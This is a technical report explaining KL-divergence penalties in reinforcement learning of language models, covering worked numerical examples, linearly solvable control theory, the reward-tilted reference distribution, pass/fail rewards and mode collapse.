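# KL regularization and anchoring to the pretrained model in reinforcement learning of language models

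## What is being penalized: policies, reference models and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning (RL) is one of the main ways developers change a language model's behaviour after its initial training on text. Without a constraint, RL moves the model toward whatever scores well. KL regularization adds a term to the training objective that penalizes the model for drifting from a frozen copy, usually the model as it was before RL began. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the copy.

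### From text predictor to policy

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters on a very large body of text so that the token that comes next gets a higher probability. The loss, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, treat this as imitation of an implicit teacher, the unknown distribution that produced the text. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which people continue a given passage. Pretraining therefore favors true continuations over false ones only to the extent that true ones are more common in the text.

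Multiplying a language model's next-token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole passage. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used this to treat a language model as a policy, which in RL means a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. The situation is a prompt x, the action is a response y, and the model, which generates responses token by token, defines a probability π(y | x) for every possible response. Treating the model as a policy doesn't change its parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues began RL with a policy identical to their existing language model.

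RL then repeats three steps: the policy generates responses to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each response a number (the reward), and an update changes the parameters. The update raises the log-probability of responses whose reward is above a baseline, such as the average for that prompt, and lowers it for the rest. Unlike in pretraining, the model trains on text it generated itself, and only the reward determines which responses become more likely. The version of the model that generated the responses is called the sampling policy.

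RL from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from a second network, the reward model, which predicts human judgments. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the standard recipe. Labelers wrote demonstrations, on which OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, and then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used RL to push the policy toward responses that it scored highly. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, keeps the same training loop but replaces the reward model with a program. The Tulu 3 checkers compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or tested whether a response obeyed a stated constraint, and gave 10 for success and 0 for failure. A checker has fewer errors for the policy to exploit than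 a learned reward model does, but it tests only what its programmer thought to check.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of two algorithms that recur throughout this literature. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It alternates between sampling a batch of actions and making several passes of gradient updates over that batch. A clipping rule limits how much each round can improve the training objective by changing the probabilities of the sampled actions. In language-model training, PPO usually runs with a second trained network, the value model, whose prediction of the expected reward serves as the baseline.

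Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline instead of a value model. It also puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, whereas PPO-based RLHF subtracts it from the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines this difference in placement.

### KL divergence, for one token and for a whole response

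Write π for the policy and ρ for the reference model, the frozen model from which the penalty measures distance. The KL divergence between them is

KL(π || ρ) = Σ π(y) · ln[ π(y) / ρ(y) ],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. The reference gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and the policy gives them (0.9, 0.1). Then

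KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

An observer who sees only the tokens can try to infer which model generated them. If it was the policy, each token adds 0.368 nats of evidence for the policy on average, and ten independent tokens typically bring the odds to about 40 to 1.

The B term in the sum is negative, but the total is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A single sample's log-ratio can be positive or negative, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out. In the example, it is +0.588 when the policy emits A and −1.609 when it emits B. Training code estimates the KL from such samples alone, so the estimate is noisy.

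Swapping the two models also changes the result, to 0.511 nats. Practitioners still talk about "KL distance". In *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert accepts the phrase as a colloquialism but notes that KL doesn't meet the formal requirements for a distance. The version above is the reverse KL, the usual penalty, which averages over the policy's samples. The forward KL, KL(ρ || π), averages over the reference model's samples.

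For a whole response the definition stays the same, with y now standing for a complete sequence. Nobody can carry out that sum. One of the tasks of Ziegler and colleagues used continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than 10^112 different responses. What rescues the calculation is that a response's probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token:

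ln[ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ] = Σₜ ln[ π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / ρ(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) ].

With the earlier tokens held fixed, averaging the log-ratio at position t over yₜ sampled from the policy gives exactly the KL between the two next-token distributions at that position. The response-level KL is therefore the expected sum of these token-level KLs over responses sampled from the policy. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) states it in this form, and *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) works through the algebra line by line.

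Because the KL divergence is an expected value under the policy, a difference from the reference adds little to it when it comes after text the policy rarely writes. Suppose the example has a second token, with the first as before. If the first token is A, the policy and the reference have the same distribution for the second; if it is B, they differ again by 0.368 nats. The policy writes B only a tenth of the time, so the total is 0.368 + 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.405 nats. If they differed after A instead, the total would be 0.368 + 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.699 nats.

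In practice, as Lambert describes, the training code samples a response from the policy, computes its summed log-probability under both the policy and the reference model, and subtracts one from the other. Training therefore requires the reference model, or another way to get its probabilities, for as long as the penalty is in use.

### The penalized objective

With these pieces the objective fits on one line. For prompts x from the training set, maximize

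E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) || ρ(· | x) ),

where r is the reward, E is the average over the policy's responses, and β, the KL coefficient, sets the weight of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues wrote the same thing as a modified reward for each sample, r(x, y) − β · ln[ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ], whose average is the line above. Since the log-ratio splits by token, the penalty can too: in the PPO set-up of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the reward model's score arrives at the last token and every token carries its own share of the penalty.

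β acts as a price, in units of reward per nat. Suppose that in the one-token example A earns a reward of 1 and B earns nothing. The table gives the value of the objective for three candidate policies.

| Policy (A, B) | Expected reward | KL in nats | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the reference | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.9 | 0.863 | 0.532 | 0.164 |
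| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.931 | 0.307 | −0.386 |

At β = 0.1 the penalty hardly matters, and the policy that always answers A scores highest. At β = 1 that policy scores worse than the reference, and the milder shift scores highest. At β = 2 the penalty on even the milder shift exceeds the reward it gains, although the exact optimum, the reference with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β), still slightly favors A. At β = 0, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, the objective depends only on expected reward and no longer includes the reference model that training started from. This setting is common, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several papers that report better performance without a KL term.

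The reference model varies. InstructGPT used its supervised fine-tuned model, so the penalty held the policy close to a GPT-3 already trained for 16 epochs on labelers' demonstrations. The Tulu 3 runs started from a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, and measured KL from that model. According to Lambert, the reference is usually an instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier RL checkpoint. The raw pretrained model is another option. Anchoring, meaning any pull that keeps the policy near the reference over the whole run, therefore does not have to keep it near a text predictor.

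Values of β from different papers are mostly not comparable. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so only the ratio between them matters. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes this explicit by dividing the objective by the reward scale. The final 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model used β = 0.05 with a reward of 10 for a correct answer, which is equivalent to β = 0.005 with the more common reward of 1. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1, which puts their β on yet another scale. Standard GRPO divides each reward's deviation from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so the ratio changes from prompt to prompt. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a question the policy gets right half the time and 0.14 on one it gets right 2% of the time. The same β therefore weighs less than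 a third as much against a correct answer on the harder question.

Averaging over tokens causes a larger discrepancy. Suppose a 500-token response has a total log-ratio of 10 nats, and β is 0.05. The penalty subtracted from the reward is 0.5 if the code sums over tokens but 0.001 if it divides by length, even though the reported β is the same.

β also doesn't determine how far the policy ends up from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL values. In some experiments, they instead adjusted β during training to reach a target KL. One target was 8 nats for 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token, which is close to the KL in the two-token example. *Tulu 3* reports that a weaker starting model reached the same reward as a stronger one, but at a larger KL with the same β. The KL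 a run reached, labeled as per token or per response, is usually more informative than β.

### Three distances that share a name

So far "distance" has meant distance from the reference model, but RL papers also use KL to measure the policy's distance from the sampling policy, the slightly older version that generated the current batch. Schulman and colleagues tested a variant of PPO with a term that looks almost identical to the one above, a coefficient β times a KL divergence. Their KL, however, is measured from the policy before the update to the policy after it, so the starting point moves forward every round. In one simulated-robot task, the first update moved the policy by a KL of about 0.02. Such a term limits the size of each step, as clipping does, but doesn't limit how far the policy can move over many steps. The β values they tried, from 0.3 to 10, are not comparable to the 0.05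 of an RLHF run.

A model can also stay close to its starting point without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model using GRPO with a reward for success or failure and no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, it stayed closer to the starting model than a model trained with supervised fine-tuning did. They attribute this to on-policy training, which uses samples from the current policy and so can only reweight responses that the model already produces with some frequency. This tendency of the method has no coefficient that can be increased and no limit set in advance.

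Confusing the reference model with the sampling policy leads to misreadings. A recipe "without KL" may still tightly limit how far each update moves the policy from the sampling policy. Such a limit, called a trust region, can be used without any anchor to the reference model. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert says that the penalty toward the reference is disappearing from 2026 recipes for tool-using models, while methods that control drift from the sampling policy are multiplying.

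In pretraining, the loss compares the model's predictions with human writing at every token. RL instead rewards responses for their outcome, such as a high score or a correct answer, however unlikely a person would have been to write them. Some recipes keep a direct link to human text by continuing to train on pretraining data during RL, as with most of the InstructGPT models. The KL penalty is the more common explicit link, but it is indirect, because it depends on what the reference model has retained from pretraining. The rest of this report covers how strong that link is and how the model changes when developers weaken it.

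## From linearly solvable control problems to language models

Control theorists adopted the KL penalty in the mid-2000s, before it was used on language models, because it turned a hard optimization problem into a set of linear equations. Researchers only later used it to preserve what a model had learned.

### A cost for changing how a system moves

Control theory often models a problem as a Markov decision process, in which a system is in some state x and an agent picks an action that sets the probabilities of the next state x′. Each step has a cost, and the agent aims to minimize the expected total. The cost-to-go v(x) is the expected total cost from x onward under the best possible choices. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which v(x) equals the minimum, over all actions, of the immediate cost plus the average of v(x′). The minimum makes the equation hard to solve, because finding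 it generally means trying every action in every state while v is still unknown.

Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), got rid of the search by changing what counts as an action. Instead of choosing from a menu such as "left" and "right", the agent chooses the next-state probabilities u(x′ | x) directly. On its own this would make the problem trivial, since the best choice would be to jump straight to the cheapest state, as *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out. Todorov therefore added passive dynamics p(x′ | x), the probabilities with which the system moves when nobody controls it, and charged for departing from them. The cost of a step is

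q(x) + KL( u(· | x) || p(· | x) ),

where q(x) is any cost attached to being in state x. Transitions that are impossible under p stay impossible under u.

In a longer paper, *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) defended the KL term as a sensible measure of control energy. For a continuous system with Gaussian noise, it reduces to the quadratic energy cost that engineers already used. His simplest example is a fair coin that the controller can bias, where heads costs 1 and tails costs 0. The total cost, including the KL term, is lowest when heads has a probability of 0.27, at 0.38. Leaving the coin fair costs 0.5, and forcing tails every time costs 0.69, all of it from the KL term.

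The linear equation comes from a change of variable. Define the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is 1 when no cost remains and close to 0 when a lot does. The part of the Bellman equation that depends on u is then the average, under u, of

ln[ u(x′ | x) / ( p(x′ | x) z(x′) ) ].

This would be a KL divergence if the product p·z summed to 1. Dividing the product by its sum, G(x) = Σ p(x′ | x) z(x′), makes it a proper distribution and leaves a true KL minus ln G(x). The KL reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions match, so the best choice is

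u*(x′ | x) = p(x′ | x) z(x′) / G(x).

What remains of the Bellman equation is v(x) = q(x) − ln G(x), or, after exponentiating,

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x′ | x) z(x′).

The equation no longer contains a minimum, and the unknown z values appear only multiplied by constants. Each state has one such linear equation, and a standard solver handles them all at once. Todorov tried this on a map of 190,914 internet routers to find the shortest path from each to a given destination. The linear method ran about five times faster than dynamic programming, and its answers were exact after rounding down.

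### Three states by hand

Put three states in a row, with state 3 as the goal. Without control, the system moves from state 1 to state 2 half the time and otherwise stays where it is. From state 2 it moves to state 3 or back to state 1 with equal probability. Each step that starts in state 1 or 2 costs ln 2, which makes exp(−q) equal to ½. The goal costs nothing, so z₃ = 1. The two remaining equations are

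z₁ = ½ (½ z₁ + ½ z₂)

z₂ = ½ (½ z₁ + ½ · 1).

The first equation gives z₂ = 3z₁, and substituting this into the second gives z₁ = 1/11 and z₂ = 3/11. The optimal control multiplies each passive probability by the desirability of the destination and rescales the results to sum to 1. From state 1, the weights are 3/11 for moving forward and 1/11 for staying, so the system should move forward with probability 3/4. From state 2, the weights are 1 and 1/11, so it should move forward with probability 11/12.

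| Behavior | Forward from state 1 | Forward from state 2 | Expected total cost from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 6 ln 2 = 4.16 |
| Always forward | 1 | 1 | 4 ln 2 = 2.77 |
| Optimal | 3/4 | 11/12 | ln 11 = 2.40 |

The optimal policy is still random, because removing the last of the randomness would increase the KL penalty by more than it would reduce the number of steps. The policy departs further from the passive dynamics in state 2, where the two destinations differ more in value.

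Repeatedly substituting the linear equation into itself gives a second way to compute z₁, because it shows that z(x) is the average of exp(−total state cost) over trajectories of the uncontrolled system. The direct route 1→2→3 has a passive probability of 1/4 and a total state cost of 2 ln 2, so it contributes 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Longer routes contribute the rest of the 1/11. We can therefore compute the value of acting optimally from trajectories of the uncontrolled system.

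### Path integrals and control as inference

In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), Kappen found the same structure in continuous time. According to Dvijotham and Todorov's *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (2012), the two lines of work were independent, and both built on a logarithmic transformation that control theorists had known for decades but had not used to solve control problems.

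In Kappen's setting, noise pushes the state and the controller adds its own push, at a cost that grows with the square of that push. The transformation works only if control costs less in directions where the noise is larger. A single number λ then sets the trade-off. Costs enter as exp(−cost/λ), so λ has the same role as the KL coefficient β in RLHF.

To find the optimal control, Kappen simulates many uncontrolled trajectories and weights each by exp(−final cost/λ). The weighted average of their first random kicks gives the control. The method is called path-integral control because it averages over paths. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces its later use in robot learning.

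The method works badly when success is rare without control. In one of Kappen's tests, a particle had to pass through one of two openings in a wall. Most unguided trajectories hit the wall, and the cost-to-go estimated from 100,000 of them was off by as much as 6. Guiding the simulation toward the openings cut the error to about 0.1 with 100 trajectories. Sampling from a language model has the same difficulty when the model almost never solves the problem.

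*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gomez and Opper, 2009) applied the KL penalty to whole trajectories instead of single steps. Its example had eight blocks in two piles of four, ten time steps, and a cost that was lowest when all the blocks stood in one pile. When that cost had a weight of 10, the optimal controller built a single stack. With a weight of 2, it left the blocks where they were. An ordinary planning program, which has no KL penalty, would have stacked them in both cases.

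Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, presents the same mathematics as a question about probabilities. He gives each step a binary variable for whether the step was optimal, and sets the probability that it was to exp(reward), with rewards of zero or below. Conditioning on every step being optimal multiplies each trajectory's prior probability by exp(total reward), as in Kappen's version. The Bayesian reading of the penalized objective comes from this conditioning. Levine assumes a uniform prior over actions, so the penalty becomes a bonus for randomness.

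Other priors are possible. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which takes its objective from Todorov and Kappen, distinguishes methods that update the prior along with the policy from methods in which a learned prior shapes the final solution. Its experiments, on simulated robots, use priors learned from related tasks.

The vocabulary of inference can mislead, though. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives an example. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either always 2 or always −2, and the agent doesn't know which. All the other actions give slightly less than 1. A sensible agent with many rounds ahead tries action 2 once, risking a loss of 3 relative to action 1, and then knows which action to take in every later round.

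An agent that follows the inference recipe weights each action by the exponential of its expected reward. If the two possibilities are equally likely, action 2 has an expected reward of 0, so with 100 actions and a temperature of 1, the agent tries it about once in 270 rounds. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the "posterior" in this framework generally has little to do with the probability that an action is the best one. Thompson sampling, an older method that picks each action with that probability, tries action 2 in half of the first rounds.

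The objection is about how an agent learns the rewards, not about the optimum once they are known. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that these algorithms do well where exploration isn't the bottleneck. For a language model, the objection means that a KL penalty gives no extra weight to responses whose reward is still uncertain. A good response that the reference model almost never writes will rarely appear in training, even if the developers would gain a lot from scoring it once.

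### Appending a token as a change of state

Almost every term in the control problem has a counterpart in text generation. The correspondence below comes from dividing the penalized objective by β and reversing its sign, so that maximizing reward becomes minimizing cost.

| Control theory | Language model |
|---|---|
| State x | The prompt and the tokens so far |
| Passive dynamics p | The reference model's next-token distribution |
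| Controlled dynamics u | The policy's next-token distribution |
| State cost q | −r/β at the end of the response, zero before it |
| Desirability z | The average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's ways of finishing the response |

The assumption that looked strange in 2006, that an agent sets transition probabilities directly, is literally true for language models. Appending a token to a text always produces the same new text, so a distribution over tokens is a distribution over next states. Dvijotham and Todorov also describe their framework this way, with deterministic dynamics and a random policy. Under Todorov's formula for u*, the ideal policy picks each token with probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times the desirability of the text it leads to. If continuations after token A have twice the average exp(r/β) of those after token B, the odds of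 A over B are twice what they were under the reference model.

In Todorov's examples, the passive dynamics are mostly random walks that contain no information about the task, so departing from them only takes control effort. When the passive dynamics are a pretrained model, or a later checkpoint that serves as the reference, departing from them can also make the policy lose knowledge. The passive dynamics of a grid also rule out most moves, whereas a language model gives every token some probability, so the penalty discourages unusual text without forbidding it.

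The third difference is that the linear equations are impractical for finding the policy, because every partial response is a separate state and there are far too many to list. Language-model developers took the objective from control theory, but they optimize it with PPO and similar algorithms.

### Where the policy does not choose the next state

A significant limitation of the framework, which Todorov noted, is that the controls and the noise must be able to cause the same transitions. The theory therefore doesn't cover disturbances that the controller can't influence. This isn't a problem for a model that writes a single response to a prompt, but it is for one that calls tools or holds a conversation, because a program or a person writes part of the text. For example, the policy can decide whether to run a search, but it can't make a successful result more likely once the search is running.

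In an example with β = 1, a model has two options that are equally likely under the reference. Answering directly always earns a reward of 6. Calling a tool earns 10 if the tool returns something useful, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. Reweighting whole transcripts by exp(reward) gives the tool call a weight of ½(e¹⁰ + 1), about 11,014, and the direct answer a weight of e⁶, about 403, so the policy would call the tool 96% of the time. That is a mistake, since the tool call earns only 5 on average. The error arises because the reweighting also raises the tool's chance of success, which the policy can't control. If that chance is held at one half, the weights are e⁵ for the tool call and e⁶ for the direct answer, and the policy calls the tool 27% of the time.

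Levine describes the same error for random environments in general. Conditioning on success makes the agent optimistic, because one very good outcome can dominate the calculation even when bad outcomes are likely. The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and take a plain average over its outcomes. Averaging costs-to-go instead of desirabilities makes the equation for z nonlinear.

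Ordinary RL training avoids this optimism because it averages rewards over what the tools and users actually return. The KL penalty also still works when computed on the model's own tokens. But an agent's ideal policy is no longer the reference model's distribution over transcripts reweighted by reward, so results that rely on that description are exact only for responses the model writes alone.

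### What the penalty was for, from 2017 to 2022

Jaques and colleagues applied the idea to sequence generation in *Sequence Tutor* (2017), describing the method in the subtitle as "conservative fine-tuning" with "KL-control". They first trained a recurrent network on data to predict the next note in a melody or the next character in a text encoding of a molecule. They then kept that network as the prior and used RL to improve a second one against hand-written criteria, such as rules of music theory. The KL penalty was meant to preserve what the network had learned from data and keep its outputs varied. Lambert places this work at the start of the line of work that leads to RLHF, followed by a 2020 paper on dialogue, also led by Jaques.

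Ziegler and colleagues (2019) applied the KL penalty to a large pretrained language model with rewards from human judgments. They used it to encourage variety and to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because labelers judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

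Their controller, which steered β toward a target KL, made runs with different random seeds comparable. Lambert gives the update rule:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

If the target is 8 nats and the policy's KL divergence is 10, the relative error is 0.25. Clipping reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At 7 nats, the error is −0.125 and β falls by 1.25%. Since no update can raise β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 updates. PPO already had a cruder controller for limiting the size of each update. Most recipes that still use the KL penalty keep β constant, and the current version of TRL, a widely used training library, no longer includes the controller.

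*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) used RL to improve summaries of Reddit posts, with a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries as the reference. The paper gives two purposes for the KL penalty. It encourages exploration and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. The InstructGPT paper (2022) gives only one reason, which is to limit over-optimization, where the policy raises the reward model's score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure.

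InstructGPT left the job of preserving older abilities to a different term. RL had made the model worse on several public language benchmarks, so OpenAI mixed in ordinary pretraining updates, adding

γ · E[ ln π(x) ]

to the objective, where x is text from the pretraining data and γ sets the weight. This mostly repaired the damage. Raising β instead lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, DROP and SQuAD.

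A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the policy's responses to the RL prompts, while the pretraining term also covers kinds of text that those prompts never elicit.

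## What distribution the penalized objective aims at

For each prompt, one distribution over responses scores higher on the penalized objective than any other. It has a short formula, so we can calculate what a given reward and β would produce if training worked perfectly.

### Deriving the target

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / ρ(y) ].

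Both sums average over the policy's responses, so they combine into one. Taking out a factor of −β and writing r(y)/β as ln exp(r(y)/β) gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / ( ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ].

The sum would be a KL divergence if the denominator added up to 1 over all responses. It adds up to Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) instead, so define

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

which does add up to 1. Substituting Z·π*(y) for the denominator and moving Z out of the sum leaves

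J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π || π*).

Only the last term depends on the policy, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing KL(π || π*). The best possible policy is therefore π* itself, the reward-tilted reference. Todorov used the same argument for next-state probabilities instead of whole responses.

The formula agrees with the one-token example, in which only A earns a reward. At β = 1 the weights are 0.5e = 1.359 for A and 0.5 for the other token, so Z is 1.859 and the target gives A a probability of 0.73. The highest possible score is ln Z = 0.620. The policy (0.9, 0.1) has a KL of 0.088 from the target, so it scores 0.620 − 0.088 = 0.532, the same value as in the earlier table.

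Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. It cancels, however, when we compare two responses:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ ρ(y₁) / ρ(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β ).

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* adds that the equivalence holds even when a network can't represent π* exactly. The best policy the network can represent is then the one with the smallest KL(π || π*), which may be quite different from π*.

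### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilted reference is the posterior. To make this exact, they set β to 1 and, adapting an idea from Levine, treat exp(r(y)) as the probability that response y is acceptable, which requires rewards at or below zero. Rewards can be shifted to meet this condition, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the target unchanged. For example, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the target is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

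Suppose two replies are equally likely under the reference model and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being inoffensive. If the reward is the log of that probability, the optimal policy at β = 1 favors the first reply by the posterior odds of 3 to 1. At β = 0.5 the odds become 9 to 1, as if two independent judges had each approved the reply. A smaller β counts the same evidence more times, and so does training again with the finished policy as the reference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the update is modest when the penalty is strong.

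On this reading, RL is one way to approximate a posterior. Korbak and colleagues point to another, filtering, in which the developer samples from the original model and discards unacceptable outputs. If rewards are never positive, keeping each sample with probability exp(r/β) produces exactly the tilted reference without training, though it may take a huge number of samples. The reading also distinguishes two possible failures, a target that doesn't describe what people want and training that doesn't reach the target. It leaves open whether a model that reaches the target still counts as a predictor.

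Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing β and doesn't explain a pattern that Bai and colleagues had found in RLHF runs, where average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL from the reference. The formula does give that curve if rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Tilting then raises the mean reward by σ²/β and gives a KL of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is σ√(2·KL). But this compares optima at different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues saw the pattern throughout training.

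### Pass/fail rewards

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The target distribution then multiplies the reference model's weight on every correct answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the weights of wrong answers unchanged, before normalization. The target's odds of success are therefore the reference's odds multiplied by exp(1/β). If the reference answers a question correctly 1% of the time, its odds are 1 to 99, and the target's odds are exp(1/β) to 99.

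| β | Odds multiplied by | Target success rate | KL from the reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.55% | 4.56 |
| approaching 0 | no limit | approaching 100% | approaching 4.61 |

For the question in the table, which has a base rate of 1%, most of the change in the target success rate happens between β = 0.5 and β = 0.1. This range depends on the base rate. At β = 0.5, the target is 7% for that question but 88% for one with a base rate of 50%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* therefore suggests choosing a target success rate and solving for β. A 90% target for the question in the table requires β = 0.147.

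Developers often use far smaller values of β. The *Tulu 3* setting, equivalent to β = 0.005 for a reward of 1, multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. The target distribution would almost always be correct even on a question that the reference model gets right once in 10⁸⁰ attempts. No training run would reach that distribution, because the policy would never sample a correct answer to learn from. With β this small, what the policy samples limits its success on hard questions, and the penalty hardly matters.

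GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which changes the optimal policy. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived this policy for pass/fail rewards and found that it depends on both the reference model and the sampling policy's success statistics. Over repeated updates, the success rate converges to a value above the reference model's.

### Choosing among correct answers

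As β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference model conditioned on success, in which wrong answers have zero probability and correct ones keep their relative probabilities. In the example, each correct answer becomes 100 times as likely, so the KL from the reference is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, however many correct answers there are. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) explain in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that, of all distributions that assign no probability to wrong answers, this one has the smallest KL from the reference.

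That preference disappears when β is exactly 0. Any distribution over correct answers then earns the maximum reward, including one that always gives the same answer. In theory, even a tiny penalty therefore determines which of these equally rewarded policies is optimal.

In practice, the KL penalty only weakly separates policies that are always correct. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives a toy example with five possible responses. The reference model assigns the three correct ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the two wrong ones 0.25 each. Conditioning the reference on success doubles the probability of each correct response, and the resulting policy has a KL divergence from the reference of ln 2 = 0.69 nats. A policy that always gives the first correct response has a divergence of ln 10 = 2.30 nats. At β = 0.001, this changes the objective by only 0.0016, so the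 policy that repeats one answer needs just 0.16 percentage points more accuracy to offset its larger penalty.

Real policies differ in accuracy because a network always leaves some probability on wrong answers. In the same example, one imperfect policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers, while another is right 98% of the time but gives the third answer in 88% of cases. The second policy's accuracy is 5 percentage points higher and its KL is 0.78 nats higher, so it scores higher on the penalized objective at any β below about 0.064. Lowering β to get closer to the ideal target can therefore favor a policy that resembles that target less.

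Training directly toward the reference model conditioned on success doesn't work with the usual reverse KL, because it is infinite for any policy that ever gives a wrong answer. Kruszewski and colleagues used other divergences that stay finite. On theorem-proving in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, models trained with settings that favor variety proved more theorems within 256 attempts than those trained with any other method they tested, though their single-attempt success was somewhat lower.

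### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

Korbak and colleagues argue that without the KL penalty, RL turns a language model into a degenerate distribution that produces only the highest-reward text. In their view, neither better exploration nor a perfectly accurate reward would prevent this, because the objective penalizes putting any probability on a response with less than the highest reward. They credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and variety.

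Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution over answers is useful because it shows how uncertain the model is, and because methods such as majority voting over several sampled solutions depend on it. This is their reply to readers who may see nothing wrong with a model that always gives the best answer, and who would rather put variety into the reward if they want it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states formally that if the reference gives every response a nonzero probability, the penalized objective has a single optimum, which also gives every response a nonzero probability. The result is correct, but it doesn't establish how large those probabilities are. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that they can be practically zero.

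If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and one earns 0.1 more reward, then at β = 0.001 the better one is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely under the target distribution. When rewards are graded and there is a single best response, a small β therefore puts nearly all the probability on that response. At this β, each nat of KL divergence reduces the objective by only 0.001, so a reward gain of 0.1 can offset a reference probability that is e¹⁰⁰ times lower.

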